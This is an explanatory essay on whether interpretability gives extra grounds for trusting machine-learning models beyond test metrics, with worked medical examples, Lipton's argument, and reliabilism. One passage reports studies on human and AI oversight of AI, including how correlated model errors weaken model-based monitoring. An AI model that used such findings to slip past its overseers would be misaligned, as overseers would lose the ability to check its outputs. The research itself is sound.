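# Is trust a good reason to make models interpretable, if metrics can already measure performance?

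## What trust, interpretability and performance metrics mean here

Machine learning produces computer programs, called models, by fitting them to examples instead of having a programmer write out the rules. Many of the most accurate models are too complicated for anyone to follow, even the people who built them. Interpretability research tries to make models understandable, and researchers often justify it by saying that people cannot, or should not, trust a model they do not understand. Lipton (2016) objected in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy. Whether he was right depends a good deal on what words such as "trust" and "interpretability" mean, and people in the field use most of them loosely.

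### How a model gets its score

Suppose a hospital wants software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital gathers 10,000 old X-rays, and radiologists label each one "pneumonia" or "clear". Engineers set 2,000 of them aside at random and train a model on the other 8,000. The model is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes the brightness of every pixel and outputs a probability of pneumonia, and any probability above one half counts as "pneumonia". Training software runs a batch of X-rays through the formula, compares the outputs with the radiologists' labels, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

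Good results on the 8,000 training images would prove little. A program that simply stored each image with its label would get all of them right and be useless for the next patient. So the engineers run the finished model on the 2,000 images they kept back, the held-out test set, and count. If the output matches the label on 1,840 of them, the model's accuracy is 92%. In symbols, for a model *f* and *n* test cases with inputs *x* and correct answers *y*:

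accuracy = (number of cases where *f*(*x*) = *y*) / *n*

Because the test cases are drawn at random, we can also calculate a margin of error. The standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the model's true rate on X-rays of this kind very probably lies between 91% and 93%.

This calculation requires only the outputs of *f* and the correct answers, with no information about how *f* works inside. Someone could do it just as well for a model on another company's server or for a human radiologist. As Lipton observes, the same is true of most common metrics in supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples.

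Accuracy is the crudest of these metrics. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test patients had pneumonia. A program that outputs "clear" every time would be 90% accurate but miss every case. The hospital would learn more from the model's sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases it catches, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. If the model's 160 errors are 100 missed cases and 60 false alarms, its accuracy is 92% and its specificity about 97%, but its sensitivity is only 50%. These better scores are still calculated from the same two columns, and the term "performance metric" covers all of them.

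Lipton notes that researchers typically get their training and test data by randomly splitting a single collection, so the two sets resemble each other. If the hospital later buys a different scanner or starts to see sicker patients, the 92% may no longer hold. Such a difference between the test cases and the cases a model is used on is called distribution shift.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

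The X-ray model is a black box, meaning that people can run it but cannot follow its inner workings. Some models are black boxes because the vendor keeps the parameters secret. This one is too large to follow, so the hospital's doctors would not understand it even if they could see every parameter.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works or why it gave a particular output. These are rather different things, and Lipton separates them.

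Transparency means understanding the mechanism itself. Suppose the hospital replaces the neural network with a small decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The questions might be whether the patient's temperature is above 38.5 degrees, whether the radiologist noted a white patch in the lower lung, and whether the patient is over 65. Each route through the chart ends in "pneumonia" or "clear". A doctor can trace any patient's route by hand and work out in advance which change in the patient would alter the result.

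Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. By that test, a model's size can matter more than its type, and a decision tree with thousands of branches may be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) are similarly cautious about the usual division between "white-box" models, such as trees, and black-box ones. A looser test requires only that each part of the model have a plain meaning, but this can also mislead. Lipton points out that in a model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted inputs, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

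A post-hoc explanation is added after a black-box model produces its output, and leaves the model unchanged. For the X-ray model, this might be a saliency map. Software calculates how much a small change in each pixel's brightness would move the pneumonia output, and colours in the pixels with the largest effect. The doctor sees a bright smear over the lower left lung. This gives the doctor real information, and the hospital has not had to swap its model for a less accurate one. But the doctor still doesn't know how the model got from those pixels to a probability of 0.87. The map also describes only this one image, and according to Lipton, moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

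An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computed, and a plausible explanation can be unfaithful. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model puts the strategy into words. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so its sentences might sound sensible regardless of what the first model was doing. People's explanations may be no more faithful. We also explain our decisions after the fact, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

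### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a model, and trustworthiness is the property of the model that would make that attitude correct. Exactly which attitude counts as trust is part of the dispute, but the everyday sense, a willingness to rely on something, is enough to show that trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, gives the example of heart patients who check their own pulse after receiving a pacemaker and only gradually learn to trust it. A sound pacemaker is as trustworthy in the first week, before the patient trusts it, as it is later. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, a 2020 article that sets out questions for researchers to ask about medical models, similarly warns that people will place limited trust in a model that is hard to explain, "despite robust and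 demonstrated statistical gains".

Trust without trustworthiness is the more dangerous case. Hong and colleagues cite a study by Bussone and colleagues in which users of clinical decision-support software relied too heavily on its recommendations over their own expertise. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists trusted the results of interpretability tools too much. So experts can misplace their trust too, and what they wrongly trust may be the explanation.

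Stanton and Jensen (2021), in *Trust and Artificial Intelligence*, a draft report for the American standards agency NIST, wrote the gap into a formula. They treat a user's trust in a system as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1:

trust = (the user's general readiness to trust AI) × (the trustworthiness the user perceives in this system, in this setting)

The system's actual trustworthiness does not appear in the formula, and it affects trust only so far as the user perceives it. They offer the formula as an illustration and call for research on how the two terms combine, but the observation behind it is old. They take an example from Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation, who noted that some people used cash machines and others avoided them, although the machines were the same for everybody.

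More trust is therefore not automatically an improvement. A prettier saliency map might raise doctors' trust in a bad X-ray model, which would leave patients worse off. In his talk *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, Spiegelhalter (2018) adopted the philosopher Onora O'Neill's advice that organisations should not aim to "increase trust". The hospital should instead want warranted trust, which people hold because the model is trustworthy and would give up if it were not.

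### How common the trust motive is

Shen collected statements from across the field that tie interpretability to trust, mostly to disagree with them. Been Kim argued in a 2015 doctoral thesis that machine learning systems must be transparent to earn experts' trust. A 2018 editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* described opening up algorithms to interpretation as "a necessary first step" towards trust. In a 2019 survey of interpretability methods, Carvalho and colleagues called interpretability "indispensable" for trust, and Google's guidance, as Shen quoted it in 2022, called it "crucial".

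Government bodies made the same argument. When NIST released draft principles for explainable AI in August 2020, it asked in its announcement why we would trust an AI's decisions without satisfactory explanations. Shen also cites Stanton and Jensen for the view that explainability is necessary to establish that a system is trustworthy. They do write that, but they list explainability as one of nine necessary characteristics, alongside accuracy and reliability. Their claim is weaker than Shen's summary suggests, because they want explanation in addition to measured performance and don't treat either as a substitute for the other. In their invented example, a critical-care doctor using a diagnostic system rates the relevance of explainability at 10 out of 10 and accuracy at 9, partly because she will have to explain the diagnosis to the patient. NIST withdrew their draft in January 2023.

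NIST has not withdrawn the general idea. Its web page on the subject calls explainable AI "a key element of trustworthy AI". The current version of Google's *Responsible AI practices*, which covers generative AI, describes interpretability as the level to which we can "question, understand, and trust an AI system". This definition is odd because it makes trust part of what interpretability means, which settles by definition whether interpretability supports trust. The same guidance also tells developers to borrow testing methods from software engineering to make sure a system works as intended "and can be trusted". Google therefore recommends both understanding and testing as routes to trust, but doesn't say what either adds to the other.

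Trust also motivates interpretability in applied work. *Artificial intelligence-oriented predictive model for the risk of postpartum depression*, a medical review from September 2025, recommends SHAP and LIME so that doctors can "better understand and trust predictive results". These two popular post-hoc tools estimate how much each input contributed to a single output.

Interviews with people who build models for a living give a better idea of this motive than official statements do. Hong and colleagues spoke to 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in banking, healthcare, software, transport and other industries, for an average of 52 minutes each. Seventeen were data scientists or machine learning engineers. Nearly all of the 22 commented on the need to gain trust in a model.

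They wanted, among other things, to be confident themselves. Many said that aggregate statistics were not enough to validate a model, and that they had to investigate and debug it before they believed it was working properly. One physician who worked with a model of patient mortality wanted not just high accuracy but also to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critical patient in intensive care.

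They also wanted to persuade their colleagues, and many said this often took precedence. A data scientist building a model for intensive care units did not think its users would ever want it without an explanation. Another interviewee said many people in his organisation were still "scared" to adopt black-box models. A third had spent years winning over internal audit and compliance teams with plots and other material they could pass on to their superiors. Their trust eventually freed his team from some constraints on which models it could use and how closely it had to monitor them.

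That last case shows why the two aims are worth separating. A builder who investigates a model may find and fix a fault, which makes the model more trustworthy. Persuasion works on the audience and can succeed even when the model is bad, in which case monitoring should not be reduced. One interviewee, a user-experience researcher, had a similar worry that once enough people in an organisation say they can all trust the AI, their colleagues are socially inclined to agree and build on top of it.

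A guarantee about a model's behaviour can also win trust, without users having to look inside the model. One head of machine learning described building constraints into a model so that a higher grade average or law-school test score could never count against an applicant. She could then guarantee this to users, which made them more inclined to trust the model.

The interviews cannot show how widespread these views are. Hong and colleagues recruited through acquaintances and referrals, and looked for people with experience of interpretability problems or of communicating a model's results to others, so the near-unanimous concern with trust is roughly what one would expect. A very large proportion of the interviewees also named legal compliance as a motive. But the study does establish that experienced model builders who already had performance metrics still felt they lacked something, which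 they called trust.

If a held-out test has already measured how often a model is right, does understanding the model give us another good reason to trust it? If so, what does that understanding provide that a better test could not?

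## The argument that accuracy already supplies trust

Lipton's objection takes up only a few sentences. He was going through the reasons other researchers gave for wanting interpretable models, and trust came first. Some of them, he noted, treat interpretability as a prerequisite for trust. He asked what they meant by trust, and whether it was simply confidence that a model will perform well. If so, he wrote, "a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose". In steps, the argument runs:

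1. To trust a model is to be confident that it will perform well.
2. If a model is accurate enough, its test results can show that it will perform well.
3. So interpretability adds nothing to trust in an accurate model.

The hospital with the X-ray model already knows that the model is right 92% of the time, give or take a point. If its doctors only want to know how often the model will be right on similar X-rays, reading through millions of parameters would not make that estimate more precise.

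The words "if so" make the argument conditional, and Lipton never asserts that trust is confidence in performance. The passage works better as a challenge. People who mean expected performance when they talk about trust can run a test, while those who mean something else should say what it is and show that their methods provide it.

The conclusion is also narrow, because Lipton keeps four other motives for interpretability: finding possible causes in data, coping with unfamiliar conditions, giving people useful information, and checking that decisions are fair. Much of what worries people who say they distrust a model falls under one of these motives. For example, his discussion of unfamiliar conditions includes a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as lower risk. A doctor who heard about that model would probably say she didn't trust it. So some of the disagreement is about which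 motive a worry belongs under.

Lipton suggests that when people who already have a model's test scores still ask for an interpretation, predictions and the metrics calculated from them sometimes fail to capture what those people care about. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits the model builders Hong and colleagues interviewed. But people may also ask for explanations out of habit or unease, and Lipton warns elsewhere against giving up predictive power as "a concession to institutional biases against new methods". So the demand for interpretations doesn't show that people want better grounds for trust.

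### How the text changed between 2015 and 2018

Lipton first wrote about interpretability in 2015, in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, an article for the data science website KDnuggets. He imagined a model that diagnoses diabetes from thousands of inputs, and pointed out that we can measure its accuracy however opaque it is. Even when we know the accuracy of several models, some may seem interpretable and others not, so interpretability must be something other than accuracy. The article made no argument about trust, but the 2016 paper applied the same observation to it. If we can measure accuracy without understanding the model, and accuracy is all that trust requires, then we can have trust without understanding.

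The title of Lipton (2017), *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, comes from an imaginary researcher who complains that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without a reason. The essay adds nothing to the argument about trust, and uses the word only in a point Lipton attributes to critics of interpretability, who say that we already trust people with every decision although we cannot interpret them either. Lipton rejected this point, replying that people can explain what they do by reference to how the world works, and that the critics themselves still ask other people for explanations.

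Lipton repeated his objection that researchers seldom ask doctors or lenders exactly what they want, or whether any method could provide it. He argued that if the public will accept only a lending model that understands what a loan is, no interpretation technique could win acceptance for one that merely predicts labels from inputs.

In 2018, two magazines of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), *ACM Queue* and *Communications of the ACM*, printed revised versions of the paper. The core of the trust passage is almost the same as in 2016, but three changes to the surrounding text matter.

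Near the beginning of his paper, Lipton describes an image classifier whose training pictures contain no orange objects except basketballs. The classifier might learn to call every orange object a basketball and still score highly on held-out pictures from the same collection. This is awkward for his own argument, because despite that score the classifier would presumably mislabel a pumpkin. He doesn't connect the example to the passage on trust.

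Lipton also tightened his account of when people can safely hand control to a model. In the 2018 text, the model may make mistakes "only" on the kinds of cases where people make them too.

The last change is to a question in the introduction. In *ACM Queue*, Lipton asks whether interpretability simply means a low-level understanding of how a model works, and in *Communications of the ACM* he asks whether trust requires such an understanding. He leaves the question open, but if trust does require it, no test score could supply trust, and the argument fails at its first step.

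### Other things trust could mean

Lipton lists three other senses of trust. Each may require interpretability, or only a different measurement.

A person might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. A questionnaire could measure this, but a performance metric cannot, because ease is a fact about the person. Interpretability may well put people at ease, but so may a colleague's recommendation or an incorrect saliency map. Ease has practical value because people will not use a model they do not trust, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and a hospital gains nothing from an accurate model that its doctors ignore. But this is a reason to give doctors something reassuring, whether or not it is true. Lipton therefore warned that building transparent models to win doctors over might conflict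 with the longer-term goal of improving health care, and that explanations designed to satisfy people may be plausible but misleading.

Trust might instead mean confidence that a model will do well at what we want, when this differs from what the test measures. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help a police department decide where to send officers. We might trust its forecasts but not trust it to account for racial bias in the data, or for how it contributes to over-policing some neighbourhoods.

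In a hypothetical case, a northern and a southern neighbourhood each have 100 burglaries a month, but the police patrol the north more heavily and record 60 burglaries there and 30 in the south. A model trained on police records predicts 60 and 30, which match held-out records exactly. The department then moves more officers to the north, where they record a larger share of the burglaries, and the next month's figures seem to confirm the model's predictions.

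Looking inside the model would help a little. An analyst might become suspicious after noticing that it relies heavily on past records, but would still not know how many burglaries the police had missed. A survey of victims would provide an estimate, and the department could score the model against that instead. The department could also vary its patrols at random and see how closely recorded crime follows the officers. Both methods are expensive, but they measure outcomes and do not require understanding the model.

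Lipton agrees that richer metrics could close some of the gap between tests and real aims, but doubts that they could close all of it. For example, a hiring algorithm should account for productivity, ethics and legality, and nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. People need a better metric when they can define what they want and have the means to measure it. Otherwise, they have to judge the model another way, and understanding how it works may help.

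### Giving up control

The remaining sense of trust is being comfortable with handing control to a model. Lipton observes that this kind of trust depends on which cases the model gets right as well as how many.

Suppose a radiologist and a model each read the same 1,000 X-rays, and each makes 100 mistakes, so both are 90% accurate. If they misread the same 100 X-rays, the radiologist catches none of the model's errors by supervising it, and the hospital could let the model work alone without losing accuracy. If they never misread the same X-ray, she is right wherever the model is wrong, and her supervision could catch all 100 of its errors. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which the two sets of mistakes are unrelated and overlap only by chance.

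| | Both right | Only radiologist right | Only model right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mistakes | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Unrelated mistakes | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| No shared mistakes | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 | −0.11 |

Accuracy is 90% for both readers in every row, so it cannot distinguish between the three situations. But the overlap is easy to measure. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ), which compares how often two readers agree, in the sense of both being right or both being wrong, with how often they would agree by chance. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂:

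chance agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the radiologist and the model, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every X-ray and κ is 1. If they share no mistakes, they agree on 800 out of 1,000, and κ is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. With these accuracies, the number of model errors the radiologist could catch is 90 × (1 − κ).

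The calculation requires only a record of which cases each person or model got right. Geirhos and colleagues applied it to people and 16 image-recognition networks, using altered pictures such as line drawings and objects with the surface texture of something else. On both kinds, the networks shared people's mistakes hardly more often than chance would predict, although they shared one another's remarkably often. By Lipton's criterion, people should have supervised those networks, and they could learn this from the calculation without understanding how the networks worked.

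However, the radiologist could catch at most 100 errors. When she and the model share no mistakes, they disagree about 200 X-rays, and she is right about only half of these. The hospital gets 90% accuracy whether she always overrules the model or never does. To do better, she has to know when to overrule it, and she can't learn that from accuracy or κ. An explanation of the model's output might help her spot its errors, and so might a good measure of the model's confidence.

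Combining human and AI judgments to get close to the best possible accuracy has proved difficult. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 3,957 questions like those that arise in overseeing AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe or an answer deceptive. Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then tried rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, mostly based on how confident each side was. Across 260 configurations, the best rule in each averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sides alone. The researchers had chosen tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the potential gain from combining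 them may not be typical.

They also found that the overlap may depend on how people supervise. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, panel accuracy was 20.6% when raters could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, compared with 36.7% when they worked unaided. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not establish cause. But if seeing the model's answers leads people to make the same mistakes, a hospital that measured the overlap while its radiologists worked alone would overestimate how many of the model's mistakes they could catch when they can see its answer.

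*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why a model's help can lead to worse decisions. In its analysis, the value of an AI's advice is the value of the person's and the AI's information together, minus the value of what the person already knew. A very accurate AI may therefore add little. If the person treats the advice as independent evidence when it rests on facts they have already considered, they count those facts twice and may decide worse than they would alone. When the overlap in information is large enough, having a person decide with the AI's help is never best, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. Even when the overlap is small, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice as it improves, if people get no better at using it. Lipton wrote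 that supervision may always have an advantage when a model errs on cases that people get right. On this analysis, that advantage depends on how well the supervisor uses the model's output.

The same measurement matters when the supervisor is another model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, even after allowing for chance agreement. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between people and models. A second model may therefore be a less useful check than a person of similar accuracy.

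### Where the argument is open to attack

A critic can dispute what trust means, whether test results justify it, or whether the argument's conclusion follows from its two premises.

Ribeiro and colleagues, whom Lipton cites for the trust motive, distinguish between trusting a model and trusting a single prediction enough to act on it. A doctor looking at one patient's X-ray has to decide whether to trust a single prediction. The 92% accuracy is an average, and her patient may be of a kind that the model tends to get wrong. Engineers can help by calculating accuracy separately for older patients, or by checking that about 87% of the patients given a probability of 0.87 really have pneumonia. But the doctor may know something about this patient that no subgroup reflects. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence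 for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows and decide whether to accept the prediction.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Their explanation tool, LIME, highlighted words such as "Posting", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts came from the same collection, so a classifier that relied on its quirks could still score well. A defender of metrics can fairly reply that this was a bad test, and that posts from somewhere else would have exposed the problem. But someone would first have had to think of running that test, and there was no reason in the 94% score to suspect it was needed.

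If trust is only confidence in a model's performance, and a test can supply that confidence, then interpretability is not *necessary* for trust. Lipton draws the much stronger conclusion that interpretability would serve no purpose. That follows only if nothing else could make us more confident once we have the test results. Ribeiro and colleagues recommended explanations in addition to accuracy metrics, so the weaker conclusion does not contradict their position.

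The extra premise is often false. Say the hospital's engineers have their 92%, but think there is a 20% chance that the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but not in general. The shortcut might be a mark that one scanner leaves on its images. They have a way of inspecting models that finds such a shortcut 70% of the time when there is one, and never reports one that isn't there. These numbers are invented too. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of a shortcut falls to

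(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

The engineers are now 93% sure that the model has no such shortcut, up from 80%. They have better reason to expect it to perform well at other hospitals, although its measured accuracy has not changed. They might have learned the same thing from a trial at a second hospital, and if the trial were cheap they might not bother with the inspection. But the inspection is still useful to a hospital that cannot run the trial.

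Lipton's conclusion holds if the hospital uses the model only on X-rays like the 2,000 in its test. Any shortcut that worked on the test images would also work on the new ones, so finding it would give the engineers no reason to revise the 92% figure.

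## The view that tested reliability is enough

Lipton offered his objection as a challenge, but other writers hold outright that good testing can justify trust in a black box. By trust they mean confidence, based on evidence, that a model will do a particular job well. On this view, people can often trust a model without knowing how it works.

### What a test guarantees

In 1963, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one. Suppose the hospital tests its X-ray model on *n* independent cases. If *p* is the model's true accuracy and *p̂* is its accuracy on the test, then for any margin ε:

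P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With 10,000 cases, the margin is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model gets 92% of them right, the hospital can be 95% confident that its true accuracy is between 90.6% and 93.4%.

With the 2,000 cases the hospital actually used, the margin is 3 points. This is wider than the standard error suggested, because Hoeffding's inequality is not an approximation and holds for any true accuracy. It also holds for any model. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a neural network with a billion parameters gets the same guarantee as a flow chart with three questions.

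A perfect record supports a tighter bound. If a model's true error rate is *q*, the chance that it makes no errors in 3,000 independent cases is (1 − *q*)^3000. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.1%, so after 3,000 cases without an error we can be 95% confident that the model is wrong less than about once in 1,000 cases. To lower the bound to one error in a million, the hospital would need about three million cases without an error.

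The engineers can also weaken the guarantee without noticing. If the 10,000 X-rays come from only 2,500 patients, the cases are not independent, because a model that misreads one of a patient's images will probably misread the others. If they try 50 models on the same 10,000 cases and keep the best, its score will partly reflect luck. A margin that covers all 50 models at once is about 1.9 points, compared with 1.4 for a single model.

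The most important assumption is that the cases the model is used on come from the same population as the test cases. Suppose the model is correct for 96% of walk-in patients and 76% of patients in intensive care (invented numbers again). If 80% of the test cases were walk-ins and the rest were in intensive care, its accuracy on the test would be 92%. At a hospital where half the patients are in intensive care, it would be 86%. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but the bound applies to accuracy on the test's mix of patients, not the hospital's. According to Shen, a common mistake with early medical models was to test a model on data from hospital A and conclude that it would work at hospital B, when the evidence supported only a conclusion about hospital A.

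People who think that testing is enough can accept all of this. If a test is doubtful, they would call for a better test, such as a trial at hospital B.

### The case from medicine

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors already rely, rightly, on treatments they cannot explain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote his main examples in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* before arguing against him. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it helps. Other writers have added penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy to the list. If doctors had insisted on an explanation first, their patients would have gone without these treatments.

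Plausible explanations have done a good deal of harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. Another mistaken theory led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by bone marrow transplants. In a trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed the disease and died at higher rates than those who did not.

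London notes that roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and that half of those that reach phase III, the last and largest round of trials, fail there. Companies usually have some theory of why a drug should work before they develop it, so the failure rate suggests that untested theories are a poor guide to which drugs will work.

London thinks explanations are valuable in some fields. Structural engineers understand the relevant causes almost completely, so they can correctly explain why a bridge will stand. Medicine is one of the oldest practical sciences, but its knowledge of causes is still patchy. He cites Aristotle's remark that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people with theory alone.

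The alternative to a black-box model is usually a doctor whose reasoning not everyone can follow either. Patients often differ from the people who took part in the trials, and doctors adjust for differences such as age and other illnesses using experience they can't fully put into words. Two equally qualified doctors may adjust in different ways. The model is at least easier to test. Shen points out that a model is in effect deterministic, since it gives the same output for the same input and random settings. The hospital can test it on 10,000 old X-rays overnight and repeat the test after every change, which is more testing than any radiologist would accept.

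London concludes that some patients will suffer if a hospital chooses a less accurate model because it is simpler. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits make up for this harm. Some members of the public seem to share his priorities. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

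London wants more than a high score before hospitals trust a model. He proposes that regulators treat models rather like drugs, which they approve for particular conditions. Hospitals could use a model only for tasks on which testing had shown it to be accurate and reliable, and regulators would discourage other likely uses. Developers would test it on several data sets that reflect the variety of places it might be used, and look for conditions in which it fails. Researchers would then run prospective trials, which recruit patients first and then follow them, to compare the model with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Afterwards, the hospital would keep auditing the model as medical practice changed.

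So testing the X-ray model on the 2,000 held-out images would be only a first step. The history of medicine supports this demanding programme better than it supports relying on accuracy scores, because drug trials measure whether patients get better. Accuracy on held-out images shows only how often the model's outputs match the labels.

Models also differ from drugs in ways that might matter. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. Aspirin's mechanism is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. The first difference is a good reason to repeat the tests after every update and to be wary of models that update themselves, but it doesn't apply to a model whose parameters the hospital has frozen. The second is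 a bigger problem for London's argument, because developers can often choose a more understandable model and need a reason not to.

### From accuracy to benefit

London supports this view by arguing that understandable models may be less accurate. Hatherley and colleagues reply that accuracy alone does not ensure that patients benefit. A correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor believes it and acts on it, which may not happen even when the model is accurate.

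They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts seem especially prone to this, as do people who have seen the algorithm make even a small mistake or who find it opaque. Doctors may also want something other than maximum accuracy. In one study they describe, some pathologists said an AI system didn't have to be very accurate. They saw its job as only drawing their attention to suspicious areas of an image, which they would then interpret themselves.

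An invented example shows how a less accurate model could do more good. Suppose that doctors working alone are right 85% of the time. They follow a black-box model with 95% accuracy in 60% of cases, and a transparent model with 92% accuracy in 90% of cases. If there is no pattern to the cases in which they ignore the advice, their overall accuracy is:

black box: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 85% = 91.0%

transparent model: 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 85% = 91.3%

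The hospital would do slightly better with the transparent model. But if doctors followed the black box in 70% of cases, they would reach 92.0%, and the hospital should prefer the black box. The argument therefore depends on how doctors behave, and Hatherley and colleagues claim only that less accurate models may sometimes lead to better health. They think a blanket preference for accuracy can be a lethal prejudice too.

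This is a good reply to anyone who would choose a model by its accuracy score. It is weaker against London's actual proposal, because a prospective trial measures what happens to patients when real doctors use the model. If the doctors ignore it, the trial will show little benefit. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black-box models could greatly benefit medicine and that the risks may eventually become small enough to justify using them. The remaining dispute is over which model developers should build before they have trial results. Hatherley and colleagues argue that even an unreasonable preference among doctors gives developers a reason to build something doctors will use.

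They also briefly mention that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may not exist. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that simpler models can match deep neural networks when the data consist of naturally meaningful measurements, as medical data often do. If she is right, a hospital could often require an interpretable model without giving up accuracy. That would remove London's reason for accepting a black box in those cases, although the hospital would still have to test the model it chose.

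### Reliabilism

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism is one account of why a good record should justify belief. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck.

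Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied this to computer simulations. A large simulation goes through far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so if we had to check the steps before believing the result, we could never believe it. They argue that we don't have to. Researchers are justified in believing the results if the simulation is reliable, and they can find evidence of that outside the simulation. Durán and Formanek call this computational reliabilism, and describe four sources of evidence, now usually known as reliability indicators:

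- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models give the same result. In one example, researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and another that divided the population into a grid of cells.
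- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows which methods have worked before.
- Expert knowledge covers the judgement of the people who build the system and assess its results.

They consider expert judgement weak evidence by itself, and validation much stronger.

Their theory is stricter than Goldman's in one way. Goldman requires only that a process be reliable, not that anyone show that it is. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for thinking that the indicators are themselves reliable. If a faulty program generates the random numbers that a simulation starts from, for example, the results may be worthless however carefully researchers check the rest. But the reasons for trusting an indicator need justification too, and Durán and Formanek admit in a footnote that they cannot say where the chain ends.

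Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medical AI. They imagine a black-box system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a dose because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can follow its calculations. They don't think explanation software would solve the problem of opacity, partly because such software may be opaque too. Of the four indicators, they put the most weight on expert knowledge, because so much of medicine depends on it.

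Reliability in this sense is more than a high score. Durán (2025) illustrates this in *Beyond transparency* with a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photos to train it to classify people as criminals or non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common metric called the area under the curve. Strictly, this means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the network would give the one labelled criminal a higher score about 95% of the time. Durán takes it to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time. Wu and Zhang also retrained the network with the labels shuffled, and its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not overfitting.

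Durán argues that these results give no reason to believe that any particular person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to anything known about either. He therefore divides the indicators into three types: technical performance, including accuracy; fit with scientific knowledge; and whether the system stands up to debate, replication and testing by a wider community. The face classifier does well only on the first.

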